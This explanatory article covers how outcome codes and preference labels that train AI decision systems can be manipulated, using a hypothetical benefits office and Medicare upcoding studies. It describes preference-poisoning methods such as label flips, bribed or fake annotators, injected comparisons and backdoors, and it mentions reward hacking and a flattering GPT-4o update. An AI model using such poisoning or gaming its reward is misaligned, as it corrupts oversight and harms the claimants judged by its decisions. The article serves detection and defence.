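# Manipulation of the outcome measures and feedback that train AI decision systems, and how to detect it

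## How outcomes and ratings become training signals, and who can alter them

Many organisations use AI systems to decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan or which tax return an inspector opens. Such a system learns what counts as a good decision from records of how earlier decisions turned out, ratings of its output, the written instructions that raters follow, and programs that compute a score. Anyone with an interest in the system's behaviour may try to alter this evidence, and the next version of the system will then learn from the altered evidence. Computer security researchers have studied attacks on training data since about 2006, mostly under the name "data poisoning". Economists and social scientists have worried since the 1970s about the related problem of what happens to a statistic once someone's pay or budget depends on it.

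### One case in a benefits office

A hypothetical but realistic example is a benefits office that receives more claims than its investigators can check. Its AI system has two parts. A predictive model estimates the chance that investigating each claim would find an overpayment, and the office investigates the claims with the highest estimates. A language model then writes a short memo telling the investigator what to look into and why. The predictive model learns from recorded case outcomes, and the language model learns from staff ratings of its memos. Staff follow a written scoring rule when they rate memos, and an automatic judge uses the same rule to score memos when staff have no time.

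In March a woman renews her claim for housing support, stating that she lives alone. The model puts her near the top of the list because another claimant has given the same address. An investigator visits and learns that the other claimant is her brother, who slept on the sofa for five weeks over the winter. She never reported his stay, which under the rules should have cost her €140. The investigator has to pick an outcome code from a menu. Either "overpayment confirmed" or "no significant finding" would be reasonable, and the investigator picks "overpayment confirmed".

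That code is an *outcome metric*, a recorded quantity that the office uses to judge whether a decision turned out well. At the end of the month a program copies it into the training table. In July the woman wins an appeal and the office cancels the debt, but the appeals team keeps its results in a different database, so the training table still holds "overpayment confirmed" even though nobody lied. In August the engineers retrain the model, and the extra example of a shared address leading to a confirmed overpayment makes it rank the next shared address a little higher. Claims that the office chose not to investigate have no recorded outcome, so the table can't show whether the model was wrong about them.

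The memo about this claim feeds a second loop. The language model had drafted two versions, draft A, which mentioned that the brother's stay might have been temporary, and draft B, which firmly recommended a fraud interview. A staff member compared them and chose B because, under the scoring rule, raters should prefer "a clear recommendation". The choice is a *preference label*, a record that a judge preferred one of two responses. A preference label is one kind of *feedback signal*, which is any judgment of a system's output that the developer uses for training, including star ratings and automatic scores. The scoring rule is part of the *guidance*, the written instructions, scoring rules and reward programs that define what human or AI judges should reward.

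### From preference labels to a changed model

Preference labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, another AI system or an automatic verifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, argues that this choice determines which distinctions the trained model can learn. For example, a rater who has never carried out a home visit cannot teach the memo writer what makes one go well.

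One label concerns only two memos. To score memos that nobody has compared, the office trains a *reward model*, which learns from preference labels to predict which outputs people will rate highly. The usual statistical assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model. Every output has a hidden number, its reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

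P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of that difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training works backwards from the recorded labels to find the rewards that make them most probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice.

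A *label flip* reverses a preference label so that the worse response counts as the better one. Suppose staff have compared cautious memos with confident ones 100 times and preferred the cautious memo in 80 of them. The reward model's best-fitting lead for caution is ln(80/20), about 1.39. If somebody flips 20 of those 80 labels, the lead drops to 0.41. After 31 flips it falls just below zero, and the reward model scores confident memos higher. Each flip has the most effect where honest staff agree. If the reward model already has response A ahead of response B by 3, another label for A barely changes that lead, while a label for B changes it about twenty times as much (the ratio is e³).

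The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so a memo's raw score of 7.2 can't be interpreted on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, by its calibration and by the behaviour it leads to. These checks are sound for ordinary noise, but they can miss tampering with the labels. Held-back pairs from the same pool contain the same share of flipped labels, so a reward model that has learned the corrupted preferences will do well on them. The office therefore also needs a *reference set*, a smaller set of items whose labels come from a trusted source under separate control.

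*Preference tuning* changes the memo writer itself, training the model towards outputs that judges prefer. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to generate responses that the reward model rates highly. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the judges saw.

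Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred memo and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, with more weight on pairs that the current model orders wrongly. This makes training simpler but inspection a bit harder. Under RLHF, a reviewer can test the reward model before it influences the memo writer. DPO has no such intermediate step, so a flipped label affects the memo writer directly. After training, a reviewer can still calculate the reward that DPO implies for any response, which is proportional to the logarithm of how much likelier training has made that response, provided the office has kept the frozen starting model and its training settings.

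Lambert also distinguishes preference tuning from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. The benefits office does something similar when a script awards a point for each document a memo cites. Replacing raters with a script removes the opportunity to bribe them, but it gives whoever writes the script the same power over the reward.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

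Goodhart's law grew out of the UK's change of approach to monetary policy in 1971, an experience that Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The law says that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...", in the wording repeated in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). For example, a shared address predicted overpayments while nobody acted on it. Once claimants learn that it triggers a visit, some of them will give a cousin's address, and the shared address predicts overpayments less well.

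Hennessy and Goodhart analyze a simple case in which a statistician fits a prediction model to unmanipulated historical data and publishes it. People who want a high score can shift one of their recorded characteristics by an amount a, at a cost of (c/2)a². If the model gives that characteristic a weight β, the shift gains them βa, so the best shift is β/c and the prediction ends up too high by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the error. The arithmetic is the same for claimants who want a low risk estimate and shift the characteristic the other way. The statistician can correct for this by calculating the expected shift in advance and lowering the model's baseline to match. But the correction requires knowing c and, more importantly here, having historical data that no one has manipulated. At the benefits office, the claims that people adjust this year enter next year's training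 table.

Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate their social programmes, stated a more pessimistic pair of laws in the 1970s. The more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator for their decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrated both. Some officers inflated the rate by keeping complaints off the books until they had solved them. Sentencing was also distorted, because burglars could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed.

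The two laws suggest different precautions. Goodhart's law holds even if everyone reports truthfully, so having honest staff does not protect against it. Campbell's law concerns pressure on the people who produce the figure, which is a reason to value records made before that pressure began. Campbell trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, although the vote had far more safeguards, because until recently nobody had used the census to allocate power. By the same reasoning, the benefits office's best baseline is probably the outcome codes recorded before it trained anything on them, and it should keep an untouched copy.

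### Four explanations for one rising number

Suppose the share of investigations ending in "overpayment confirmed" rises from 30% to 45% in one district within a quarter. This could be honest error. A software update may have made "confirmed" the default, so that an investigator who skips the field records a finding by accident. It could also be *genuine improvement*, a real change in the thing measured, made in response to the metric. Investigators who know that head office watches the figure may have started to check bank statements before each visit and now catch overpayments that they used to miss.

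Investigators behind on a target might instead write up late paperwork as an overpayment. *Misreporting* means recording a false value without changing the thing measured. It is tempting whenever the person reporting also benefits, as with US Medicare insurers, whose payments rise with the diagnoses they record. Misreporting often overlaps with *manipulation*, which means deliberately changing an outcome metric or feedback signal to make the trained system behave differently. An investigator who pads the figures for a bonus may not care how the model responds, but padding them so that it sends more visits to a disliked neighbourhood is manipulation. The training table and the damage look the same in both cases, but the motive matters later, when deciding on discipline and guessing where else to look.

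Or the change may have started in the model. After retraining, it may have shifted towards claimants with complicated work histories, whose files almost always contain some small discrepancy. Every code is correct, but the office recovers almost nothing. In *reward hacking*, a model in training finds ways to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the broader pattern, in which optimising a metric improves a system up to a point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful. Sincere ratings can cause the same problem, as they did with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had become flattering.

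Other evidence can partly separate these explanations, which the curve alone cannot do. A second team can reinvestigate a random sample without seeing the original codes. If it often disagrees with them, the cause is error or misreporting. Error from a software default should begin on the day of the update and affect everybody, while misreporting tends to cluster by person, by team or in the days before a deadline, although a careful misreporter can spread it out. If the second team agrees with the codes, the cause could still be reward hacking rather than genuine improvement, because reward hacking can raise the numbers even when every code is correct. To tell the two apart, the reinvestigators also have to answer the question behind the code, such as "was this worth a visit?", and the engineers should run the previous model on the same month's claims to see whether the new one is choosing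 a different sort of case.

### Who can reach the signal

The people who can alter the training signal at the benefits office include many who would never describe themselves as working on AI.

| Role | What they can change | What they might gain | Trace they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy unit that defines the metric | What counts as an overpayment, the minimum sum, the cut-off date, which cases drop out | A programme that looks successful; a larger budget | Dated definitions; a jump in the series with no change in the underlying findings |
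| Investigators who report outcomes | The code and amount on each case; when to close it | A met target, a bonus, fewer difficult visits, more visits to people they suspect | Login and time of each entry and edit; conflicts with repayments and appeal results |
| Manager who chooses the judges | Who rates memos, and which memos each person sees | Ratings that favour the manager's view, with no false label | Rotas and assignment logs, if the manager used a system that keeps them |
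| Staff and AI judges who rate | Individual preference labels | Easier work, a favour to a colleague, a bribe | Labels tied to an account; disagreement with others on the same pair |
| Author of the guidance | What every judge rewards, all at once | A system that follows the author's priorities | Version history; a shift in all judges' labels on the same date |
| Suppliers of data or software, including claimants | Claim details, default codes, records in transit, the starting model | Contract renewal, hidden defects, an undeserved payment | Delivery records and file fingerprints; mismatches between source records and the training table |
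| Engineers who run the training | Which rows count and how much, the reward program, the final model | Better reported performance; payment from outside | Code history, settings and training logs, which they may also be able to edit |

Published research describes how raters like those in the benefits office could corrupt labels and gain from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, list ways for an attacker to corrupt preference labels: sign up as an annotator, pay existing annotators, open fake accounts, or submit false choices through malware on someone else's device. They also explain why manual screening is unreliable. Preferences have no correct answer to check against, so a label someone was paid to give may look like an unusual but honest preference. If a rater disagrees with colleagues, that is reason to review the rater's work,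 but it is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Raters also differ in how they can intervene. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) distinguishes flipping labels in an existing dataset from injecting new comparisons. A staff member who only judges the pairs shown on screen can flip labels, while a supplier who delivers a batch of finished comparisons can inject new ones, choosing both the memos and the verdicts. Counting the rows and tracing each one to a request would expose some injections but no flips.

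Agreement between raters is an even worse guide to label quality when someone manipulates the scoring rule or the choice of raters. If whoever writes the scoring rule adds a line that favours fraud interviews, conscientious raters will apply it consistently, and agreement, the usual measure of label quality, may well rise. A manager who gives all the disputed memos to three hard-liners will get sincere labels from each. Checking individual labels won't reveal the manipulation in either case, because every label is correct by the standard the rater was following.

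The right-hand column is also optimistic, because a trace is useful only if the person who leaves it cannot erase it. In a small office, the same senior investigator may report outcomes, rate memos and redraft the scoring rule, so comparing labels with outcomes would compare that person's opinion with itself. The problem is worse with engineers, because they often administer the system that stores the logs.

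### The NIST taxonomy as a check

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI systems. The current edition, from March 2025, has an uncorrected error on the page where the index of attack identifiers begins, so it is worth checking an identifier before quoting it. The kind of *poisoning* that matters for the benefits office is manipulation by adding or altering training data. NIST uses the word more widely, for any attack at the training stage, and sorts poisoning mainly by its effect.

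Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance overall. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen cases or, in one variant, on a whole subpopulation, such as every tenant of one landlord. Backdoor poisoning plants a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. At the benefits office, the trigger might be a reference on the claim form that always produces a low risk estimate. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself, which an engineer or a supplier of the starting model could do. The taxonomy also lists what an attacker must control: training data, labels, source code, the model, the inputs at the time of use, or just the ability to send queries.

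Most of the table applies here. Investigators and raters control labels. Claimants control the content of a claim but not the verdict on it. NIST calls poisoning under this limit clean-label poisoning, and gives the example of malware authors who submit files that antivirus tools then label. Backdoor attacks usually require control of both the training data and the later inputs, so a claimant would generally need an accomplice inside the office or at a supplier. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues include RLHF among the stages open to poisoning, because developers may deliberately gather its data from many people.

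Researchers study targeted poisoning mostly in the clean-label setting, where the attacker does not control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who does control them can simply add several mislabelled examples, and the model will learn the wrong label. The literature has therefore concentrated on outsiders, but the office is most exposed to insiders, because its investigators choose the labels from a drop-down menu. For subpopulation attacks, the taxonomy cites an impossibility result on defence and recommends access controls, data validation and records of where data came from instead.

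According to the taxonomy, availability poisoning is usually detectable because standard measures like accuracy fall sharply, but this depends on the test data being correct. The benefits office measures accuracy against the same outcome codes it trains on, so a model that has learned a general pattern of over-recording will score well.

NIST's judgment that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice also rests on the assumption that outsiders seldom control any part of training. The exceptions NIST documents are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples sent to the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept updating on material that outsiders supplied. A benefits office that retrains its model every few months on what its staff type updates more slowly, but it gives the same sort of access to people with more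 lasting motives to alter the data.

Some entries in the table have no real counterpart in the taxonomy. An engineer who rewrites the reward program comes close to what NIST calls source code control, but a policy unit that redefines "overpayment" has touched no data, label, parameter or code, and neither has a manager who picks sympathetic raters. Vassilev and colleagues mention "data collection and scoring" among the dependencies in an AI supply chain, but the attacks they then describe are data poisoning and model poisoning. They also exclude design flaws that involve no adversary, which rules out honest error and most reward hacking. These limits are reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks, but an auditor who worked only from its list would never ask for the rota of raters or last year's version of the scoring rule.

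## Checking outcomes reported by the people being measured

A hospital that loses money for infections caught on its wards also records where each infection was caught, so it can write that the patient arrived with it. A school judged on its dropout rate can list a pupil who stopped coming as having moved to another school. A complaints agency can close a file as "resolved" after one unanswered phone call. These entries change nothing for the patient, the pupil or the person who complained. Each looks normal to someone who reads only that file, because some patients do arrive with infections and some pupils do change schools.

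Researchers have studied this kind of misreporting most closely in US health insurance. Medicare is the government's insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now get their cover through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025). A *risk adjustment* model sets the payment for each member by predicting next year's costs from the member's age, sex and diagnoses, so insurers are paid more for sicker members. *Upcoding* means reporting a diagnosis that the member does not have, or one worse than the member's actual condition. The insurer then collects the extra payment without having to pay for extra treatment.

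Medical providers can be the source of false diagnosis codes. In August 2026 The Villages Health, a medical group in Florida, agreed to a $542 million settlement over what the Justice Department described as fake diagnosis codes for its Medicare Advantage patients between 2020 and 2024 (Parduhn 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). The insurer Humana bought the group in 2025, after the period in question. A month after the settlement, federal inspectors published audits of two insurance plans that had often exaggerated how ill their members were, leading to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

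### Why a higher reported rate proves little

Suppose an insurer reports malnutrition in 6% of its members and the government's own scheme records it in 4%. The insurer may have invented a third of its cases. Alternatively, its members may be older and poorer, or it may send nurses on home visits that find cases other doctors miss, which is the defence insurers usually give. Adjusting for age and income helps with the difference in membership but not with the effect of home visits.

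Equal rates don't rule out false reporting either. An insurer that delivers meals to frail members might cut real malnutrition from 4% to 3%, then add false codes for another 1% of members. Its reported rate would still be 4%, the same as the government's, but a quarter of its reported cases would be false.

The research field closest to this problem is *strategic classification*, which studies decision rules for people who will change their details to get a better decision. Much of it aims to keep the rule accurate. For example, *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* shows that a classifier built on causes of the outcome has the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large adaptation, if the noise in the data stays within certain bounds. Miller, Milli and Hardt, in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and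 effect to separate gaming from improvement. A borrower who earns more has improved, while one who opens a fourth credit card just to raise their credit score has gamed it. Both the higher income and the fourth card are real, so a method that separates these cases will not find a false record.

### Estimating the false share from what happens next

If some of the malnutrition cases an insurer reports are false, the condition will seem less deadly than it is, because a false diagnosis doesn't raise an old person's risk of dying within the year as real malnutrition does. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published at NeurIPS as *Disentangling misreporting from genuine adaptation in strategic settings*, uses this difference to estimate misreporting.

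The estimator needs a second, "clean" dataset, recorded where nobody gained by misreporting. It also needs a later event that the condition really affects, such as death. The formula is:

false share of reported cases = (clean effect on reported cases − observed effect) / clean effect on unreported cases

A disease might raise the yearly death rate from 10% to 30% in the clean data, an effect of 20 percentage points, but by only 14 points among the cases an insurer reports. If the disease has the same effect on everyone, the share of false reports is (20 − 14)/20, or 30%. Counting deaths gives the same answer. Out of 100 reported cases, 70 people have the disease and 21 of them die, while 30 do not have it and 3 of them die. That makes 24 deaths, 14 more than the 10 expected among 100 people without the disease.

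The two clean effects differ when the disease is more dangerous for some people than for others. The numerator uses the effect on the kind of people the insurer reports as ill, while the denominator uses the effect on those it reports as healthy, because the false cases came from people without the disease. If the disease would have added only 16 points to the death rate of the people reported as healthy, the same 6-point gap implies a false share of 37.5%.

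In practice, an analyst trains two models to predict death from the diagnosis and background characteristics such as age, one on the clean data and the other on the insurer's data. For every member reported as ill, each model predicts the risk of death with the diagnosis and without it. The average difference between these two predictions, calculated separately for each model, gives the two effects in the numerator. The denominator is the clean model's average difference for members reported as healthy.

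The estimated share of false records is less reliable when the condition has only a weak effect on the later event. If the disease adds 20 percentage points to the death rate, a 1-point error in the gap moves the estimate by 5 points, but if the disease adds only 5 points, the same error moves it by 20. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the later event that the condition affects most. Even a precise estimate gives only a rate for the whole organisation and does not identify which records are false.

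### The assumptions behind the estimate

The formula is correct only under these conditions:

1. The organisation misreports only in the profitable direction, so it reports everyone who truly has the condition.
2. It picks its false cases at random from the people without the condition.
3. The background characteristics cover everything that affects both the condition and the later event.
4. People with any given set of characteristics appear both with and without the condition.
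5. For people with the same characteristics, the condition has the same effect in both datasets.
6. The clean data contains no misreporting.

An analyst can check the fourth condition by counting. Zapzalka and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can confirm the third. The second and fifth seem equally untestable from these data, because checking either would require knowing the true diagnoses.

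The fifth is probably the most troublesome, because an honest insurer can break it by doing its job well. If better treatment cuts the added risk of death from 20 points to 14, the formula returns a false share of 30% even if the insurer has invented nothing. Wide screening has the same effect, because home visits find milder cases, which are less often fatal. The estimator can therefore distinguish false reports from a real change in how common the condition is, but not from a real change in how dangerous it is, and an insurer accused on this evidence would be right to say so.

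Violating the second condition favors insurers that misreport. A shrewd insurer would assign its false malnutrition codes to frail members, for whom the diagnosis is plausible. Frail people die more often anyway, so unless the background characteristics capture frailty, the observed effect shrinks less than it should and the estimate of misreporting is too low.

The sixth condition is also open to doubt. Zapzalka and colleagues treat the government's scheme as free of incentives to misreport. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) argued in *Who's Gaming the System?* that doctors in that scheme, whom the government pays for each service, may gain by recording as many diagnoses as they can. The two teams share most of their members. If the supposedly clean data also contains false cases, the estimator measures only the misreporting beyond that level and understates the total.

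### What the estimator found

Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true share of false claims. They used the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit card customers to simulate loan applicants, some of whom falsely claimed to have a job. The method's estimates stayed close to the true share however many applicants had really found work. Comparing adjusted reporting rates gave the right answer only when no applicants had found work. Because the simulated data were built to meet the method's assumptions, the test is better evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the method works on real records.

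Nobody knows what share of Medicare diagnoses are actually false, so the researchers used diagnoses that do not affect payment as a control. Insurers gain nothing by inventing those, so the estimated false share for them should be close to zero. The study followed 166,539 people who had government cover throughout 2018 and switched to a private insurer in 2019. The clean data came from 868,255 people who kept government cover, and the later event was death in 2019. The background diagnoses came from 2018, before anyone switched, so no private insurer could have altered them. The researchers kept only diagnoses that at least 1% of switchers had and that raised the death rate by more than 10 percentage points.

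| Diagnosis | Raises payment? | Estimated false share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6% to 31.1% |
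| Heart and lung failure, shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4% to 14.6% |
| Sepsis | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6% to 19.2% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9% to 19.8% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1% to 13.3% |
| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9% to 16.9% |

A negative estimate means only that the observed effect was slightly larger than the clean one. The estimates for both control diagnoses are consistent with zero, and those for four of the eight payment diagnoses are clearly above zero. The malnutrition result has some outside support, since the government later dropped that diagnosis from the payment model after long-standing suspicion about how insurers reported it.

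The researchers also analyzed the cancer and delirium codes separately for each of the four largest insurers and for all the others combined. The false share was significantly above zero in two of these five groups for the cancer code and in none for the delirium code.

The controls make it less likely that the result has an innocent explanation in healthier people tending to switch to private insurers, since that should have weakened the delirium effect as well. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that private insurers find cancers earlier or treat them better, which would lower only the cancer effect. There are also only two controls, and the interval for one of them extends to 6%. The result is good evidence that something differs between payment and non-payment codes, and misreporting is the most natural explanation, but the study can't show that any particular company lied.

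Simpler checks did badly on the same data. A comparison of reporting rates adjusted for background characteristics gave a negative false share for all four codes in the main comparison, so an auditor relying on it would have found no misreporting. A version of the estimator that ignored those characteristics found heavy misreporting even in the control codes.

Anomaly detection, which Chang and colleagues describe as a common approach to finding fraud, failed. Zapzalka and colleagues trained a detector on genuine cases from the clean data and used it to flag unusual reported cases. It flagged roughly the same rate for every diagnosis and insurer. In the loan simulation, its output hardly changed as the actual share of false records rose from zero to 20%. False records can look ordinary. Many 84-year-olds with malnutrition survive the year, so a healthy 84-year-old falsely coded as malnourished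 looks like one of them.

### When the false record is a training label

The diagnosis codes in the Medicare test are inputs to a payment model, which the government calibrates on people in its own scheme. A private insurer's false code therefore raises a payment without changing the model. If the government instead calibrated the model on private insurers' records, the false cases would make each diagnosis look cheaper to treat than it is, and honest insurers would receive too little for patients who really have it.

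The damage spreads further when the false record is the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. In the benefits office, "overpayment confirmed" is such a label. Suppose investigators in one district falsely record an overpayment in 5% of the cases that have none. A group of claimants with a true overpayment rate of 10% will then have a recorded rate of 14.5%. A model retrained on these records ranks similar claimants higher, possibly in every district, and the extra visits give the same investigators more chances to add false labels.

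The estimator can still help here, but choosing the later event takes more care, because the formula assumes that a false label has no real consequences. That is mostly true of a false diagnosis code, but a false overpayment creates a debt and perhaps another visit. Repeat findings and repayments are therefore poor choices, because the office's own reaction to the label produces them. Undeclared earnings that the tax authority finds independently would be better. Suppose that in the years before the office trained any model, the tax authority later found undeclared earnings for 25% of claimants with a confirmed overpayment and for 5% of similar claimants without one. If that 20-point gap has shrunk to 15 points in one district, about a quarter of the district's confirmed overpayments are probably false.

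Records from the clean years also become outdated as benefit rules and the population of claimants change. At some point the effect measured in those records will no longer apply, and the office would then need a new reference set.

### Ranking organisations when the truth is unknown

An auditor without clean data can still try to decide whom to visit first. Chang and colleagues start from a model of each organisation's choice. An insurer with a true diagnosis rate d* reports the rate d that maximises

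R(d) − λ · c(d − d*)

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game the system. A low λ marks a likely offender.

An outsider sees the reported rate d but not the true rate d*. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an insurer's payment equals its reported rate and the cost of exaggerating is λ times the square of the exaggeration, so the most profitable exaggeration is 1/(2λ). The first insurer has a λ of 10 and healthy members with a true rate of 5%, and it reports 10%. The second has a λ of 30 and sicker members with a true rate of 12%, and it reports about 14%. An auditor who ranks them by reported rate will check the second insurer first, although the first exaggerates three times as much. Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate alone gives only a lower limit for λ, and in this example those limits also rank the two insurers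 in the wrong order.

They solve this by comparing insurers on the same people. If the first insurer had covered the second's members, it would have reported a rate of about 17%, compared with the second's 14%. The true rate is the same in both cases, so the difference reflects willingness to exaggerate. An auditor can't run that experiment but can approximate it with standard methods for estimating the effect of a medical treatment, using the insurer as the treatment. Under the model's assumptions, this recovers the order of the λ values but not the values themselves.

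Those assumptions are demanding. All insurers must face the same payments and the same costs of exaggeration, and any difference that remains after adjusting for members' characteristics is counted as gaming. The ranking therefore can't distinguish better diagnosis from fraud, a problem the later estimator is designed to fix. Some insurer will also always rank first, even if all of them are honest.

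In simulations with 20 organisations whose populations differed strongly, the best causal method found on average 86% of the five worst offenders within seven audits, while the best anomaly detector found 52%. Ranking by payout did worse than picking at random. When the populations were alike, the causal method scored slightly below the anomaly detector.

The real-data study is much weaker. It used 37,893 people in the government's own scheme and treated each US state as one organisation, ranking the states by how readily their doctors diagnosed diabetes. The researchers compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29 (p = 0.036), with the share of outpatient physiotherapy and speech clinics run for profit. Four of the top five statistics concerned for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that profit drives upcoding.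 But about five of 104 unrelated statistics should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and recommend running the ranking alongside existing audits for a time without acting on it.

### How often an auditor must check

Audits can also stop false reports before anyone writes them. Let G be the gain from a false report, F the penalty and p the probability that an audit exposes it. An undetected false report earns G. An exposed one earns nothing, because the auditor takes the gain back, and costs F on top. The expected profit is

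(1 − p) · G − p · F

which falls to zero or below when p is at least G / (G + F).

If a false diagnosis earns an insurer $3,000, and an insurer that is caught must repay that amount plus a $3,000 penalty, the auditor must expose half of all false reports to deter them. A $9,000 penalty lowers that share to a quarter, and a $27,000 penalty lowers it to a tenth. With repayment but no penalty, the auditor must expose every false report. If an audit exposes a false report only half the time, the share of reports that need an audit doubles. Recovering the gain matters most when penalties are small. With a $3,000 penalty but no repayment, the auditor would have to expose every false report instead of half.

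The formula follows from a model by Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*. They set the gain at 1 and the penalty at c, so lying is worth 1 − (1 + c)p when the chance of an audit is p. Their main result is that, when everyone above a score threshold receives a benefit, the best policy is to audit at random, with equal probability, among all recipients who could have gained by lying. Concentrating audits on one kind of claim makes it safer to lie about the others. Suppose 1,000 people qualify, government records already confirm 200 of them, and the agency can carry out 100 audits. Each of the other 800 then faces a 12.5% chance of an audit, which deters lying if the penalty is at least seven times the benefit. Working out who could have gained by lying is computationally hard in general but manageable for common scoring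 rules.

Auditing the likeliest offenders first finds more existing fraud per audit, while auditing everyone with equal probability puts every false report at risk of being caught. If an agency audits only the top of a ranking, people at the bottom can learn that they won't be audited and start exaggerating, so it makes sense to reserve part of the budget for random checks.

The threshold also depends on the assumptions that lying costs nothing and that the liar has no honest way to qualify. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, drop both. In their example, acceptance is worth 1 and the penalty is 1, so the simple formula gives a required detection rate of 50%. But an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2. Faking saves 0.4, but an applicant who is caught loses 2 (the acceptance plus the penalty),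 so a detection rate of 20% is enough. The applicant would fake the figure at a detection rate of 5% but earn the credential at 40%.

Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more checking is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when the harm from false accusations is counted, welfare peaks at the lowest level of auditing that deters gaming. They also find that a firm that does not bear this harm will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner acting for society will prefer frequent checks with milder penalties, although both policies can satisfy the same deterrence formula.

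### Medicare Advantage audits at the end of 2026

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, looks for unsupported diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits. Auditors compare the diagnoses an insurer reported with medical records that the insurer itself submits, so a false entry in the doctor's notes can pass the audit.

In January 2023 CMS finalised a rule that let it check a small sample of members and *extrapolate*, or apply the sample's error rate to everyone on the contract. Healthcare Dive reported that a federal judge in Texas threw the rule out on 25 September 2025 because CMS had not properly notified the industry of the changes. The judge did not find that extrapolation is unsound.

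The deterrence formula explains why insurers fought the rule. Suppose a contract covers 50,000 people and auditors sample 200 of them. If CMS can recover money only for the sampled members, each false code has a 0.4% chance of being caught, so deterring it would take a penalty of 249 times the gain. With extrapolation, every false code on the contract adds to the repayment, so the relevant probability is the chance that CMS audits the contract. CMS is auditing every eligible contract for payments made in 2019.

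Those 2019 audits cover about 550 contracts, and under the ruling they must go ahead without extrapolation, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*. The audits must also apply the "FFS Adjuster", a reduction meant to allow for coding errors in the government's own scheme. The accuracy of the government's records therefore affects how much an insurer owes, as well as how far to trust the misreporting estimator.

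CMS has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc et al v Kennedy et al*. It is still going ahead with faster audits of payment years 2020 to 2024 under a memo of 27 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *US CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026). Guidance of 20 March gave insurers until 28 August to submit their records for 2020. When it issued the guidance, CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate from those records, according to Mondaq's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026).

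Delay weakens the deterrent further. Healthcare Dive reported that in early 2026 CMS still expected its recoveries for 2011 to 2013 "soon". At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar repaid without interest after 13 years costs the insurer about 53 cents in present value. A false code would therefore be profitable even if repayment were certain, unless the insurer also faced a separate penalty, such as a fraud settlement.

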